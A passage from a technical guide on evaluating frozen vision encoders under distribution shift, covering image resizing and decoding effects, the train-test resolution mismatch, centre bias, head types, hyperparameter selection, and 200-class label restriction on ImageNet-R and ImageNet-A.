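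(1 − u)(1 − v)A + u(1 − v)B + (1 − u)vC + uvD.

Bicubic interpolation fits a smooth surface to sixteen pixels instead of four.

Plain bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from four old ones, which is enough when enlarging an image but not when shrinking it a lot. If the width and height are reduced to a quarter, each new pixel covers a block of sixteen old ones, and twelve of them are ignored. A thin wire that runs only through the ignored pixels disappears, and fine regular patterns turn into false coarse ones. Antialiasing prevents this by widening the average to include every pixel in the block. The Python library Pillow does this in its bilinear and bicubic modes, but OpenCV, another common image library, does not in its modes of the same name.

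Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, measured how much such differences matter. They built ImageNet-S, which contains ImageNet's images as three libraries decode them and as six methods resize them. They stored the results as raw numbers, so no further compression could interfere. A ResNet-50 that they trained on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method scored as follows:

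| Resizing method at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear (as in training) | 76.6% |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.5% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.3% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 74.1% |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 72.2% |

Here the choice of library affected accuracy more than the choice of interpolation formula. Switching from bilinear to bicubic within Pillow lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while switching to OpenCV's bicubic method lowered it by 2.5. Antialiasing is the likely reason, though the experiment did not isolate its effect. Networks trained on nearest-neighbour images were much less sensitive to the resizing method, with accuracy between 74.8% and 76.3% on all six.

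The size of the effect varies widely between networks. When Wang and colleagues tested a ready-made ResNet-50, switching from Pillow's bilinear method to nearest-neighbour lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, and switching to OpenCV's bilinear method raised it by 0.6. The gain is odd because they describe their ready-made networks as trained with Pillow. However, a follow-up, *SysNoise* (2023), repeats four accuracies from the same experiment and gives them as results for networks trained with DALI, Nvidia's image loader. All the ready-made networks also did best on images from DALI. OpenCV may therefore have raised accuracy only because its output is closer to the images these networks were trained on.

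Decoding the image file also introduces differences. A JPEG file stores small blocks of the picture as sums of cosine waves, which the decoder turns back into pixels. Some libraries use a faster approximation, so the colour values can differ slightly. The ready-made ResNet-50 scored 77.4% with Pillow, OpenCV or FFmpeg, but 78.1% with DALI.

*SysNoise* extends these measurements to vision transformers trained with DALI. Its ViT-Base lost an average of 0.61 points of accuracy with other decoders and 0.43 with other resizing methods, compared with 0.98 and 0.75 for a ResNet-50. Converting the colours to the video format YUV and back, as some hardware decoders do, lowered ViT-Base's accuracy by 0.93 points and the ResNet-50's by only 0.09. Calculating with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, a common way to save memory with large encoders, changed no network's accuracy by more than 0.05 points.

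Losses of half a point can matter in a comparison because they differ between encoders. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) found such differences in *Robust ART* when they ran 49 architectures on ImageNet-S. A ViT-B/16 trained with the recipe they used for all networks had a standard deviation of 0.65 points across the decoding and resizing methods, compared with 0.41 for one trained with a recipe better suited to transformers. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet-1k, made networks more robust to corruptions but less stable when the decoder or resizing method changed.

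These experiments used complete classifiers, not frozen encoders with new heads. A new head can adapt to any pipeline as long as the training and test images both pass through it, so the losses for frozen encoders may well be smaller. Using different pipelines for the training and test images should be avoided, for example reusing training features computed with Pillow and then computing the test features with OpenCV. The head is then trained on one kind of image and tested on another, and the resulting error looks like a lack of robustness.

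### Objects look smaller at test time

Even in a pipeline without mistakes, objects appear at different sizes in training and testing. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron et al., 2019) traced this mismatch to the random crops on which most image networks train. The training code picks a region that covers between 8% and 100% of the picture and resizes it to 224 × 224. The smaller the region, the larger its objects appear after resizing.

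For a square picture the effect is simple to calculate. Let σ be the side of the random region divided by the side of the whole picture. In training, the region's side becomes 224 pixels, so the whole picture would measure 224/σ. At test time the whole picture measures 256 pixels before the crop. For the same object, therefore,

size at test time / size in training = σ × 256/224.

The area share σ² is spread evenly between 0.08 and 1, so σ averages about 0.71. The ratio is then 0.71 × 1.14, or about 0.8. On average, an object appears a fifth smaller at test time than in training, and in the extreme case it appears at a third of its training size.

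Larger test images should undo this, and up to a point they do. A ResNet-50 that had trained at 224 pixels gave these accuracies on the ordinary validation set:

| Test size in pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% |
| 128 | 65.4% |
| 224 (as in training) | 77.0% |
| 256 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 76.6% |

The best test size is 288, which is 1.29 times the training size. That is close to 1/0.8 = 1.25, the factor at which objects would have the same average size in training and testing.

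Accuracy falls again beyond this point, probably because the final layer receives values in a range it was not trained on. Just before this layer, a ResNet-50 averages a grid of activations. The grid has 7 × 7 positions at 224 pixels and 14 × 14 at 448, and averages over more positions are less spread out. The remedy, now known as FixRes, is to retrain the last layers briefly at the new size. Touvron and colleagues raised the accuracy of a much larger network, with 829 million weights, from 85.4% to 86.4% by moving it from 224 to 320 pixels and retraining its last layers.

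Researchers evaluating a frozen encoder can apply part of this remedy without extra work, by fitting the head on features computed at the evaluation resolution. But if they fit the head on random crops and test it on centre crops, objects will appear smaller at test time than they did during fitting, as happened with the ResNet-50. Fitting the head on centre crops avoids this mismatch, although the features still depend on how the encoder itself was trained.

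The same curve may not hold for vision transformers. A transformer that passes only its CLS token to the head does not average a grid, but at higher resolutions its attention layers must process more patch tokens than in training. Siméoni and colleagues prepared DINOv3 for this with an extra training phase at high resolution. An encoder without such a phase may do worse at 512 pixels than at 224, which is worth checking on clean images first.

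### Resolution matters more on some test sets than on others

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on shifted images at eight sizes from 64 to 768 pixels, with and without FixRes. They compared each network's best result with its result at the size its makers had proposed. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, larger images helped across a wide range of networks and pretraining datasets, and FixRes helped further. Part of the gain may come from taking the best of eight results, which inflates the score if the size is chosen using the test set.

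They also made SI-Score, a set of artificial images that let them vary an object's size, position and rotation separately. Networks became less sensitive to all three as they and their training datasets grew. Large modern encoders may therefore depend less on the right object size than a ResNet-50 does. In the same study, the scale of the network and its data mattered much more than the test resolution.

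Results in Pinto and colleagues (2022), *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, allow a closer look at the difference between test sets. The appendix gives scores for seven networks both in an ordinary version and in a version fine-tuned at 384 pixels. Subtracting the first from the second gives these changes:

| Test set | Smallest change (points) | Largest change (points) |
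|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| ImageNet-R | −2.5 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −3.8 | +3.0 |
| ImageNet-A | +8.3 | +16.7 |

The networks changed along with the resolution here, so larger images don't account for all of the gains. But scores rose by 8 to 17 points on ImageNet-A and by only one or two on clean images, so ImageNet-A scores from papers that use different resolutions aren't comparable. Resolution matters less for depictions such as drawings, presumably because a sketch has little fine detail to lose.

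### The zoom study and the centre bias

Taesiri and colleagues tried to find an upper limit on how many errors good framing could remove. They resized each image to 36 scales, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels, and at each scale took nine 224 × 224 crops around the points of a 3 × 3 grid. This gave 324 versions of each image, and they counted the image as correctly classified if the network got at least one version right.

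By this count, a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet classified 98.91% of the validation images correctly, compared with 82.59% for the ordinary single crop. (For both figures, a prediction is correct if it matches ImageNet's original label or any of the ReaL labels.) Even AlexNet's accuracy rose from 61.76% to 93.48%.

No one could achieve the 98.91% in practice, because choosing the right crop requires knowing the answer. With 324 attempts per image, some successes are also luck. Random guessing would succeed on 32.4% of the images if all 324 guesses were different, and on about 28% if they were independent. But luck can't explain most of the result. When Taesiri and colleagues selected the 36 most useful crops, for which random guessing gives 3.6%, the ViT-B/32 still reached 97.88%.

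They suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may consist of better implicit zooming, where newer networks are better at picking out the relevant part of a picture. The experiment is compatible with this but doesn't establish it, because a crop can also help by removing a second object, or by altering the picture slightly when the top two labels have nearly equal scores.

For evaluations of frozen encoders, the more useful finding concerns where the helpful crops lie. This table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 when it may use any scale but only one of the nine positions:

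| Test set | Centre (%) | The eight other positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with ReaL labels | 96.8 | 94.5 to 95.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 62.5 | 57.1 to 60.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.9 | 38.3 to 41.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 46.5 | 21.2 to 27.6 |
| ObjectNet | 69.3 | 46.8 to 62.5 |

ImageNet-A and ObjectNet have a strong centre bias: the object is nearly always in the middle, with other things around it. In ObjectNet, moving the crop sideways lowers accuracy by about 7 points, and moving it up or down lowers it by about 20. This fits Taesiri and colleagues' explanation that people took the photographs with phones, in long formats, since the crops in a tall, narrow picture lie close together from left to right and far apart from top to bottom.

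Enlarging each image and keeping only its centre exploits the bias. This alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%, and ViT-B/32 reached 24.69% at best. ResNet-50 also improved because ImageNet-A was filtered to keep photographs that this kind of network misclassified with one particular framing, and it classifies some of them correctly with another.

Zooming in on the centre of the image helped all the ImageNet-trained networks but not CLIP. A tighter crop can therefore narrow the gap between an ImageNet-trained encoder and a CLIP encoder even when neither encoder changes. No single way of cropping suits every test set. When Taesiri and colleagues combined the predictions from several zoomed-in crops, accuracy rose on ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet but fell on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

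### Equal numbers of patch tokens

"The same resolution" is ambiguous for vision transformers, because they divide images into square patches whose size varies between models. DINOv3 uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, while its predecessor DINOv2 uses 14 × 14. At 224 × 224 pixels, a photograph would become 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens in DINOv3 and 16 × 16 = 256 in DINOv2. DINOv2 would therefore divide the same picture more finely and use more computation to process it.

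The DINOv3 comparison instead keeps the number of patch tokens equal across encoders. Encoders with 14-pixel patches receive 448 × 448 images, and those with 16-pixel patches receive 512 × 512 images. Since 448/14 = 512/16 = 32, both have 32 × 32 = 1,024 patch tokens, and each token covers the same share of the image.

The encoders with 16-pixel squares receive 31% more pixels this way. The extra pixels add no detail for a typical ImageNet photograph. The central square of a 500 × 375 picture has only 375 × 375 original pixels, so both sizes are enlargements. With larger originals, such as ObjectNet's phone pictures, the 512-pixel version keeps more detail. Encoders with equal token counts can still need different amounts of compute, because the compute per token depends on the size of the network.

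The same encoder can therefore have two sets of published scores. The DINOv2 paper tested its largest model, ViT-g/14, on shifted sets at 224 pixels, which gives 256 patch tokens. In the DINOv3 results table, the same model has 1,024 patch tokens. Only the second set of scores is comparable with DINOv3's own, because resolution strongly affects scores, particularly on ImageNet-A.

The difference between the two sets of results can't be attributed to resolution alone. The two papers used separately fitted heads, which may differ in their learning rates and input features. Some heads receive only the CLS token, while others also receive the average of the patch tokens. The evaluations may also differ in how many answers they allowed on the 200-class test sets and in how they enlarged the ImageNet-C files. Isolating the effect of resolution would require running one script on the same weights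 at 224 and 448 pixels, refitting the head each time.

### One pipeline for all encoders, or each encoder's own

Pinto and colleagues used the same pipeline for every model in their main results. They resized each image to 256 pixels, took a centre crop of 224 pixels, and normalised the colour values by shifting and scaling them with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation. They considered this fairer and argued that tuning the pipeline for each model would require separate data to avoid overfitting the test set. In the appendix, they repeated the tests with the settings that timm, a widely used library of image models, recommends for each network.

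Switching to the recommended settings left the conclusions unchanged for three of the four families of networks, but not for BiT, a family of large ResNets. The clean accuracy of the biggest BiT network rose from 78.16% to 84.49%. The smallest one's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 10.97% to 26.89%, which put it ahead of ViT-B/16. (The text of the appendix gives 38.98% for ImageNet-A, but the accompanying table lists this as the network's score on ImageNet-R.) The recommended settings can differ from the common ones in several respects, so the experiment doesn't show which difference had lowered BiT's accuracy.

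If an encoder loses six points on clean photographs under the common pipeline, that suggests the pipeline doesn't suit it. Its scores on shifted sets then reflect the wrong settings as well as the shift. Tuning the settings on the shifted sets risks overfitting, but there is little such risk in using settings that the encoder's developers recommended beforehand.

A drawback of recommended pipelines is that they don't all crop images the same way. If one encoder's settings crop to 87.5% of the shorter side and another's keep all of it, the centre bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet may favour the first for reasons unrelated to its features.

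A reasonable compromise is to standardise only the settings that an encoder does not depend on. Normalisation, interpolation and resolution should match each encoder's own training, with equal token counts where the encoders can handle them. The framing, the decoder and the treatment of stored files can be the same for all encoders. Scoring ImageNet-A and ObjectNet a second time with a different crop is also worthwhile and takes little computation. If two encoders swap ranks when the crop changes, their order on those sets is not evidence that one is more robust than the other.

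## Fitting the classifier on frozen features

The encoder computes features for the ImageNet training photographs, and researchers fit a classifier, called a head, on those features. They use at least four kinds of head, take the features from different places in the encoder, and choose the head's settings in different ways. Any of these choices can change the score on a shifted test set by several points, even with the same encoder.

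### The linear probe

The probe from the goldfish example computes s = Wz + b, with one score for each of the K classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

Fitting the probe means finding the W and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, usually with a penalty on large weights:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | zᵢ) + λ‖W‖².

Here N is the number of training images, p(yᵢ | zᵢ) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label of image i, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one whose correct label gets 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the loss.

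A linear probe can separate classes only with flat boundaries. It ranks goldfish above lobster when (w_g − w_l)·z + b_g − b_l is positive, where w_g and w_l are the rows of W for the two classes. If the goldfish features formed a shell around the lobster features, the features would still distinguish the two classes, but no flat boundary could separate them.

The same expression shows how a shift can cause errors. Suppose fog moves every feature vector by the same amount δ. The goldfish's lead over the lobster then changes by (w_g − w_l)·δ, which depends on the head's weights along δ. If clean photographs hardly vary in that direction, the cross-entropy term barely constrains those weights. The penalty pulls them towards zero, and without it they stay close to their random starting values. Two probes can therefore agree on nearly every clean photograph but differ on foggy ones.

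### The k-NN vote

A k-NN classifier compares the features z of a new image with each stored vector zᵢ by cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors:

sim(z, zᵢ) = z·zᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖zᵢ‖).

It keeps the k most similar vectors, and each class y receives the total

V(y) = Σ exp(sim(z, zᵢ)/τ), summed over those of the k neighbours that have label y.

The classifier predicts the class with the largest total. Lowering the temperature τ gives the closest neighbours more influence. Suppose k = 3, and the neighbours are a lobster with similarity 0.70 and two goldfish with similarities 0.62 and 0.60. At τ = 0.1, the total is 1,097 for lobster and 493 + 403 = 896 for goldfish, so the prediction is "lobster". At τ = 0.5, the totals are 4.1 and 6.8, so the prediction is "goldfish".

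The k-NN head relies on images of the same class having features that point in similar directions. Unlike a linear probe, it has no weights that can be set near zero for the parts of a feature vector that encode lighting or drawing style. An encoder that keeps a lot of this information may therefore do well with a probe and badly with k-NN. The k-NN head has only k and τ to tune, but its bank must not contain copies of the test images.

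### Attention-based heads

A linear probe on the CLS token can use only what the encoder has put into that one vector. An attention-based head reads all the patch tokens and learns which ones to use. In its simplest form it has one learned vector q, called a query, and computes a weighted average of the patch tokens z₁ to zₙ:

z̄ = Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·zⱼ).

Patches that match the query get large weights, so the head can focus on a goldfish, for example, and ignore the wallpaper. A linear layer then classifies the pooled feature z̄. Efficient probing (ICLR 2026) uses several queries, so it can attend to different parts of the image, and rescales the result before the linear layer.

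The developer billpsomas released trained heads of this kind for 37 frozen encoders in *Efficient Probing heads*. The largest DINOv3 encoder has the best clean accuracy, 88.36%. Siméoni and colleagues report 88.4% for the same encoder with a linear probe on its CLS token, so the more flexible head seems to gain nothing here, although the two evaluations may differ in resolution and other details. The list covers only clean accuracy, so it doesn't show whether learned attention helps on shifted images. Learned attention could help by ignoring an unfamiliar background, but it could also hurt if the head learns on ImageNet to attend to a background that usually accompanies the object.

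Flexible heads also make encoders harder to tell apart. For video, Siméoni and colleagues used a much larger attention head, with four blocks before the final pooling, and remarked that it made the differences between encoders less visible. A head that large can compensate for some of the encoder weaknesses that a linear probe would expose.

### Classifiers built from text prompts

Encoders trained on pictures with captions come with a text encoder that maps text into the same space as the image features. To build a classifier, the user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a goldfish" for every class, computes its text vector tₖ, and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image features. If all vectors have length 1, the class scores are again s = Wz, with the text vectors as the rows of W. Unlike in a linear probe, W is not fitted on ImageNet.

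An encoder trained without captions needs extra training before it can work this way. Siméoni and colleagues trained a text encoder to match the features of a smaller DINOv3 model, following the dino.txt recipe that others had applied to DINOv2. Their tables give scores with both kinds of head for this DINOv3 model and for SigLIP 2, a Google encoder trained on captioned pictures. Both encoders have the ViT-L architecture, with about 300 million weights.

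| Encoder | Head | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | linear probe | 89.2% | 75.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | text prompts | 95.7% | 84.4% |
| DINOv2 | linear probe | 79.1% | 64.7% |
| DINOv2 | text prompts (dino.txt) | 88.8% | 74.5% |

Text prompts score 6 to 10 points higher than a fitted head on these sets. On clean ImageNet, the fitted head appears to do better. SigLIP 2 reaches 83.1% with prompts and 87.06% with an efficient-probing head. Fitting a head on ImageNet may therefore raise clean accuracy but lower accuracy elsewhere.

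The numbers don't establish this, because the two kinds of head may not have chosen among the same classes. A prompt classifier can easily be limited to the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, while a probe may choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Resolution, by contrast, favored the probes, which had 1,024 patch tokens per image to the prompts' 576. In the DINOv2 comparison, the training data also differed, since the dino.txt recipe used captioned pictures that the probe never did.

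Because the heads learn from different things, a drop in accuracy means something different for each.

| Head | What it takes from ImageNet | What a low shifted score can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one weight per feature and class | the features lost the class, or the weights rely on cues that the shift removed |
| k-NN | a bank of labelled features | the shift moved the image closer to the wrong photographs |
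| Attention-based | weights and a rule for choosing patches | as for the probe, or the head attended to the wrong patches |
| Text prompts | only the class names | image and text features match poorly, or the wording is bad |

A table that compares encoders should use the same kind of head for all of them. If there is room for a second kind, k-NN is a good addition to the linear probe because it takes little compute to tune.

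### CLS token or averaged patches

A linear probe needs a single vector per image. Siméoni and colleagues use the CLS token after the encoder's last normalisation step. Another common choice is the average of the patch tokens, which also works for encoders without a CLS token, such as Apple's AIMv2. The average weights every patch equally, so if an object covers 5% of the picture, about 51 of 1,024 patch tokens lie on it. The others mostly describe the surroundings, though attention will have spread some information about the object to them.

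Two studies led by Ambroise Odonnat allow a rough comparison between the CLS token and averaged patch tokens. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes on the CLS token of a supervised vision transformer with 86 million weights. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) used averaged patch tokens from a transformer of the same size, also pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On eight of the nine datasets the studies share, averaged patches from the final layer beat the CLS token from its best layer, by up to 5.4 points. However, the studies prepared their training images differently, so the choice of token may not explain the whole gap. The comparison is also weak evidence about DINOv3, whose training shapes the CLS token differently.

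### Features from earlier layers

In the larger of the two studies, Odonnat and colleagues investigated where inside a transformer the most useful features are. Each block of a transformer has an attention module, in which the tokens exchange information, and a feedforward network, which widens each token's vector (typically fourfold), applies a nonlinear function and narrows it again. The block adds the outputs of both to a running vector that it passes on. The researchers recorded eight intermediate results in every block, including the widened vector after the nonlinear function, which they call the activation.

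They did this for 15 encoders with between 22 million and 7 billion weights, from four families: supervised vision transformers (ViT), DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2. Together these have 340 blocks and 2,720 places to probe. The team tested each place on 18 datasets and on 15 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, which contains tiny photographs in ten classes. This gave 89,760 results, which the paper describes as "nearly 90,000".

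Features from the best place in the encoder beat the usual final-layer output by up to 10 points. The best place was an activation in 64.8% of the 270 encoder-dataset pairs and the output of a block in only 5.9%. The gains were larger on datasets where the encoders did badly to begin with (the rank correlation between difficulty and gain was 0.87).

These gains are upper limits, because the team picked the best place for each pair by its accuracy on the test images. Someone without test labels could not make that choice. Odonnat and colleagues call the figures "oracle" gains for this reason, and they also tested a fixed rule that needs no search, which is to use the activation of the last block. Average accuracy over the 18 datasets shows how it did:

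| Encoder | Usual final output (%) | Last activation (%) | Best place, chosen on test labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 61.8 | 55.2 | 65.2 |
| ViT-L | 66.0 | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| DINOv2, largest | 79.5 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 71.0 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 76.6 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
| DINOv3, largest | 83.9 | 83.1 | 85.0 |
| AIMv2, largest | 82.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 |

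The fixed rule helped in 63.7% of the 270 pairs, but it lowered the average for ViT-B and for three of the four DINOv3 encoders. The paper also reports that the rule recovers 41.9% of the best possible gain. This figure averages the share recovered in each pair, presumably counting a loss as zero. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, for example, ViT-B lost 6.4 points where the best possible gain was 0.4, which would otherwise enter the average as −1,600%. Averaging the accuracies instead, over all 15 encoders, gives a gain of about 0.3 points for the fixed rule and 2.2 for the best place. The 0.3 may be slightly too high, because the team chose the activation after seeing how often it won on these same test sets.

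The failure on ViT-B fits the smaller study, in which Odonnat and colleagues found that activations from the middle of an 86-million-weight transformer did best on the more heavily shifted datasets, while activations from its last layers did very badly. They suggested that an earlier normalised vector in the block is safer to use when the size of the shift is unknown.

Most of these results concern transfer to new tasks. Odonnat and colleagues fitted a probe for each of the 18 datasets on that dataset's own training images, so the probes for corrupted datasets learned from images with the same corruption as the test images. Only one experiment follows the procedure for shifted test sets. In it, they fitted the probe on 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on the 10,000 test images with five types of corruption at severities 1, 3 and 5. As severity rose, the gain from probing at the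 best place grew and the best depth moved towards earlier layers.

This trend calls for caution, partly because most answers at severity 1 are already right, which leaves little to gain. Choosing the best of up to 320 places by accuracy on the test labels also favors lucky results, and luck can inflate the gain more when accuracy is lower. Luck could also explain some of the change in depth. If the best place on mild corruptions is near the last layer, random variation can only move it earlier. But with 10,000 test images the sampling error is at most half a point, so luck alone is a poor explanation for large gains.

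Earlier work had suggested that middle layers help only in encoders trained to predict an image piece by piece. The smaller study objects that this work tested vision encoders only on ImageNet, which was part of their pretraining data. It attributes the advantage of middle layers over the last layer to the distance between the pretraining images and the new ones. As a good control for this, it fine-tuned the same transformer on each new dataset, and the last layer became the best one. On this account, the last layers specialise in the images that the encoder trained on.

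For an ImageNet head, the final layer remains the sensible default, partly because other papers use it. A user who wants to try earlier layers can choose the layer on held-out ImageNet photographs, like any other setting.

### Choosing the settings on source data only

The cleanest way to choose settings is to hold out some of the ImageNet training images, say 50,000 of the 1.28 million, fit every candidate head on the rest, and keep the one with the best accuracy on the held-out images. This leaves the official validation images for measuring clean accuracy. Siméoni and colleagues did this for their video heads, fitting on 90% of the training data and choosing on the other 10%, but not for their ImageNet heads.

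The learning rate needs a wide search because the right value depends on the scale of the features. If one encoder's features are ten times as large as another's, each training step changes W ten times as much, and the scores, which are the product of W and the features, change a hundred times as much. A single learning rate for all encoders would favour those whose feature scale suits it. The DINOv3 search runs from 0.0001 to 5, a factor of 50,000. If the best value lies at either end of the range, the search should extend beyond that end.

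Another remedy is to standardise the features by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers must come from the ImageNet training features and stay the same for the shifted images. Recomputing them on the foggy pictures would adapt the classifier to fog, even without labels.

The number of epochs, or passes through the training data, also affects accuracy. Siméoni and colleagues train for 10. The efficient-probing heads were allowed up to 90, but billpsomas found that 12 of the 37 peaked early, seven of them at epoch 6. Stopping every head at the same late epoch would have lowered accuracy for those encoders. Like the other settings, the stopping point should therefore be chosen using held-out source images.

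The strength of regularisation, here the penalty on large weights, is usually chosen from only a few values, as in DINOv3's protocol. Odonnat and colleagues used a single value, C = 1, for all their probes. In the usual convention, C multiplies the summed loss, so the penalty per image weakens as the dataset grows. It differs by a factor of 135 between their smallest training set, with 1,020 images, and their largest, with 138,000. The activations also have more dimensions than the block outputs, so the same C may not suit both. To check whether width alone explains the gains, the team probed the widened vector just before the nonlinear function. For ViT-L this scored 64.3%, below both the activation (68.2%) and the usual output (66.0%). Width alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, but tuning C separately for each probed location would have made the comparison more conclusive.

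Training augmentation means fitting the head on randomly altered versions of each photograph. The DINOv3 protocol uses random crops, despite the mismatch in object size that they cause. Random crops also require more compute, because the encoder has to process every image again in each epoch, although all 30 candidate heads can use the same features from each pass. Without augmentation, the encoder processes each image once, and every candidate head can be fitted on the stored features. Either approach is acceptable if it is the same for all encoders. The augmentation should not include blur or noise, because the head would then be trained on some of the corruptions that ImageNet-C tests.

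### The best of many heads

Choosing the head on the shifted images themselves inflates the score in two ways. In this invented example, someone fits three heads on the same features and splits a shifted test set into halves:

| Learning rate | Held-out ImageNet (%) | Shifted set, first half (%) | Shifted set, second half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| 0.1 | 85.2 | 63.0 | 61.9 |
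| 1 | 84.8 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The head selected on ImageNet scores 60.1% on the first half of the shifted test set. The head selected on that half scores 63.0% there but 61.9% on the second half, which wasn't used for selection, so about 1.1 points of its score were luck. It still beats the ImageNet-selected head on the second half by 1.3 points. That advantage may be real, but a user without labels from the shifted distribution can't know which head to pick.

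Choosing the best head by its test accuracy inflates the reported score more when there are more candidates. Suppose 30 heads all have a true accuracy of 60% on a set the size of ImageNet-A, with 7,500 images. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.57 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 30 would on average score 2.04 standard errors too high, at about 61.2%. Heads fitted on the same features make mostly the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller. If they disagreed only on a tenth of the images, with an even chance of being right on each, the best head would gain just under 0.4 points on average. Repeating the selection for every test set would inflate the scores on all of them, and a laboratory that tried more heads would inflate its scores more.

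### Does clean accuracy favour fragile heads?

Selecting on ImageNet avoids these problems, but some researchers would object that it picks the wrong head. Cues that work only on ImageNet raise clean accuracy, so the selected head may be the one that relies on them most. The differences in clean accuracy are also often tiny. In the invented table, heads separated by 0.2 points of clean accuracy differ by more than a point on shifted images.

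The digit-and-vehicle experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that the head can matter this much, since replacing it raised accuracy by 35 points on the same features. But they refitted the head on images with random pairing, and no search over learning rates on the original images could have found that head. The CIFAR-10-C result is closer to the usual situation. If the best layer moves earlier as corruption becomes more severe, a layer chosen on clean images will tend to be too deep. The text-prompt scores support the same conclusion, with the caveat about the permitted answers.

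Taori and colleagues found that models with higher clean accuracy nearly always do better on ImageNet-V2 too. This relation holds across different networks and may not hold across 30 heads on one encoder, but it makes clean accuracy a reasonable guide when the shift is mild.

None of this evidence comes from an ordinary search, in which the heads differ only in learning rate and weight decay. Researchers could test one with little compute by scoring all 30 heads on the shifted sets and publishing the range next to the score of the head selected on ImageNet. If the range is half a point, the objection hardly matters for that encoder, but if it is five points, a two-point lead over another encoder could come from the selection rule. Selecting on separate corruptions, as Mitrovic and colleagues do, might help with noise and blur, although it offers no obvious help with drawings or overturned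 chairs.

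## Matching labels and computing the scores

A fitted ImageNet head produces 1,000 scores for every image, always in the same order. Output 0 stands for the tench (a kind of fish), output 1 for the goldfish, and so on. Label numbering differs between test sets, so evaluation code needs a class mapping, a table that links each label to the right output. ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C cover all 1,000 classes, so each label has exactly one output. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only 200 classes each, and ObjectNet shares 113 with ImageNet, so for these test sets the evaluator must also decide how to handle the remaining outputs.

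### Choosing among 200 answers or 1,000

Suppose the head gives a cartoon goldfish from ImageNet-R these (invented) scores:

| Output | Score | In ImageNet-R? |
|---|---|---|
| comic book | 9.1 | no |
| goldfish | 8.4 | yes |
| lobster | 5.2 | yes |

When the code considers all 1,000 classes, the prediction is "comic book", which counts as wrong. Restricting the code to the 200 classes of ImageNet-R changes the prediction to "goldfish". This restriction can raise accuracy but never lower it, because a correct class that scores highest among all 1,000 also scores highest among the 200. It may explain the twelve-point difference between the two published ImageNet-R accuracies of a supervised ResNet-50.

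Evaluations on the 200-class sets usually restrict the answers to those classes. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) describes this convention for ImageNet-A, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes it for ImageNet-R. *Natural Adversarial Examples* explains that the two networks used to filter ImageNet-A were also restricted to its 200 classes. One used 200 of its 1,000 outputs, and the other was fine-tuned on the 200 classes alone. The two networks had similar accuracy on clean photographs, which suggests that dropping outputs from an existing head works about as well on such images as training a smaller head.

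Restricting predictions to the 200 classes in the test set avoids marking a model wrong for answering "comic book" to a cartoon, which is a defensible answer. But a user with a 1,000-class head doesn't know in advance which 800 classes to rule out, so the restricted score overestimates the accuracy that user would get. I would report the restricted score because other papers do, and add the unrestricted one where there is room.

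The restriction to 200 classes has to remove the other 800 outputs entirely. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* describes the excluded outputs as "effectively zeroed out". Setting them to zero is safe for probabilities but not for raw scores, which can be negative. If goldfish has the highest score among the 200 classes at −0.5, an excluded class set to zero would beat it. Code should drop the 800 outputs or set them to minus infinity. With a k-NN head, it should also remove the stored features of the other 800 classes from the bank before the search, because they can otherwise fill all k places and leave no valid votes.

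The clean accuracy in the comparison also needs to be computed over only the classes in the shifted test set. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that a ResNet-50 has an error of 63.9% on ImageNet-R and 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, a gap of 56 points. The network's clean error over all 1,000 classes is 23.9%, so using the usual clean score would understate the gap as 40 points. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the results page of the timm library, follows this rule. It compares ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R with clean runs on the matching 200 classes, and ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ReaL with the full validation set.

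### What an index mismatch looks like

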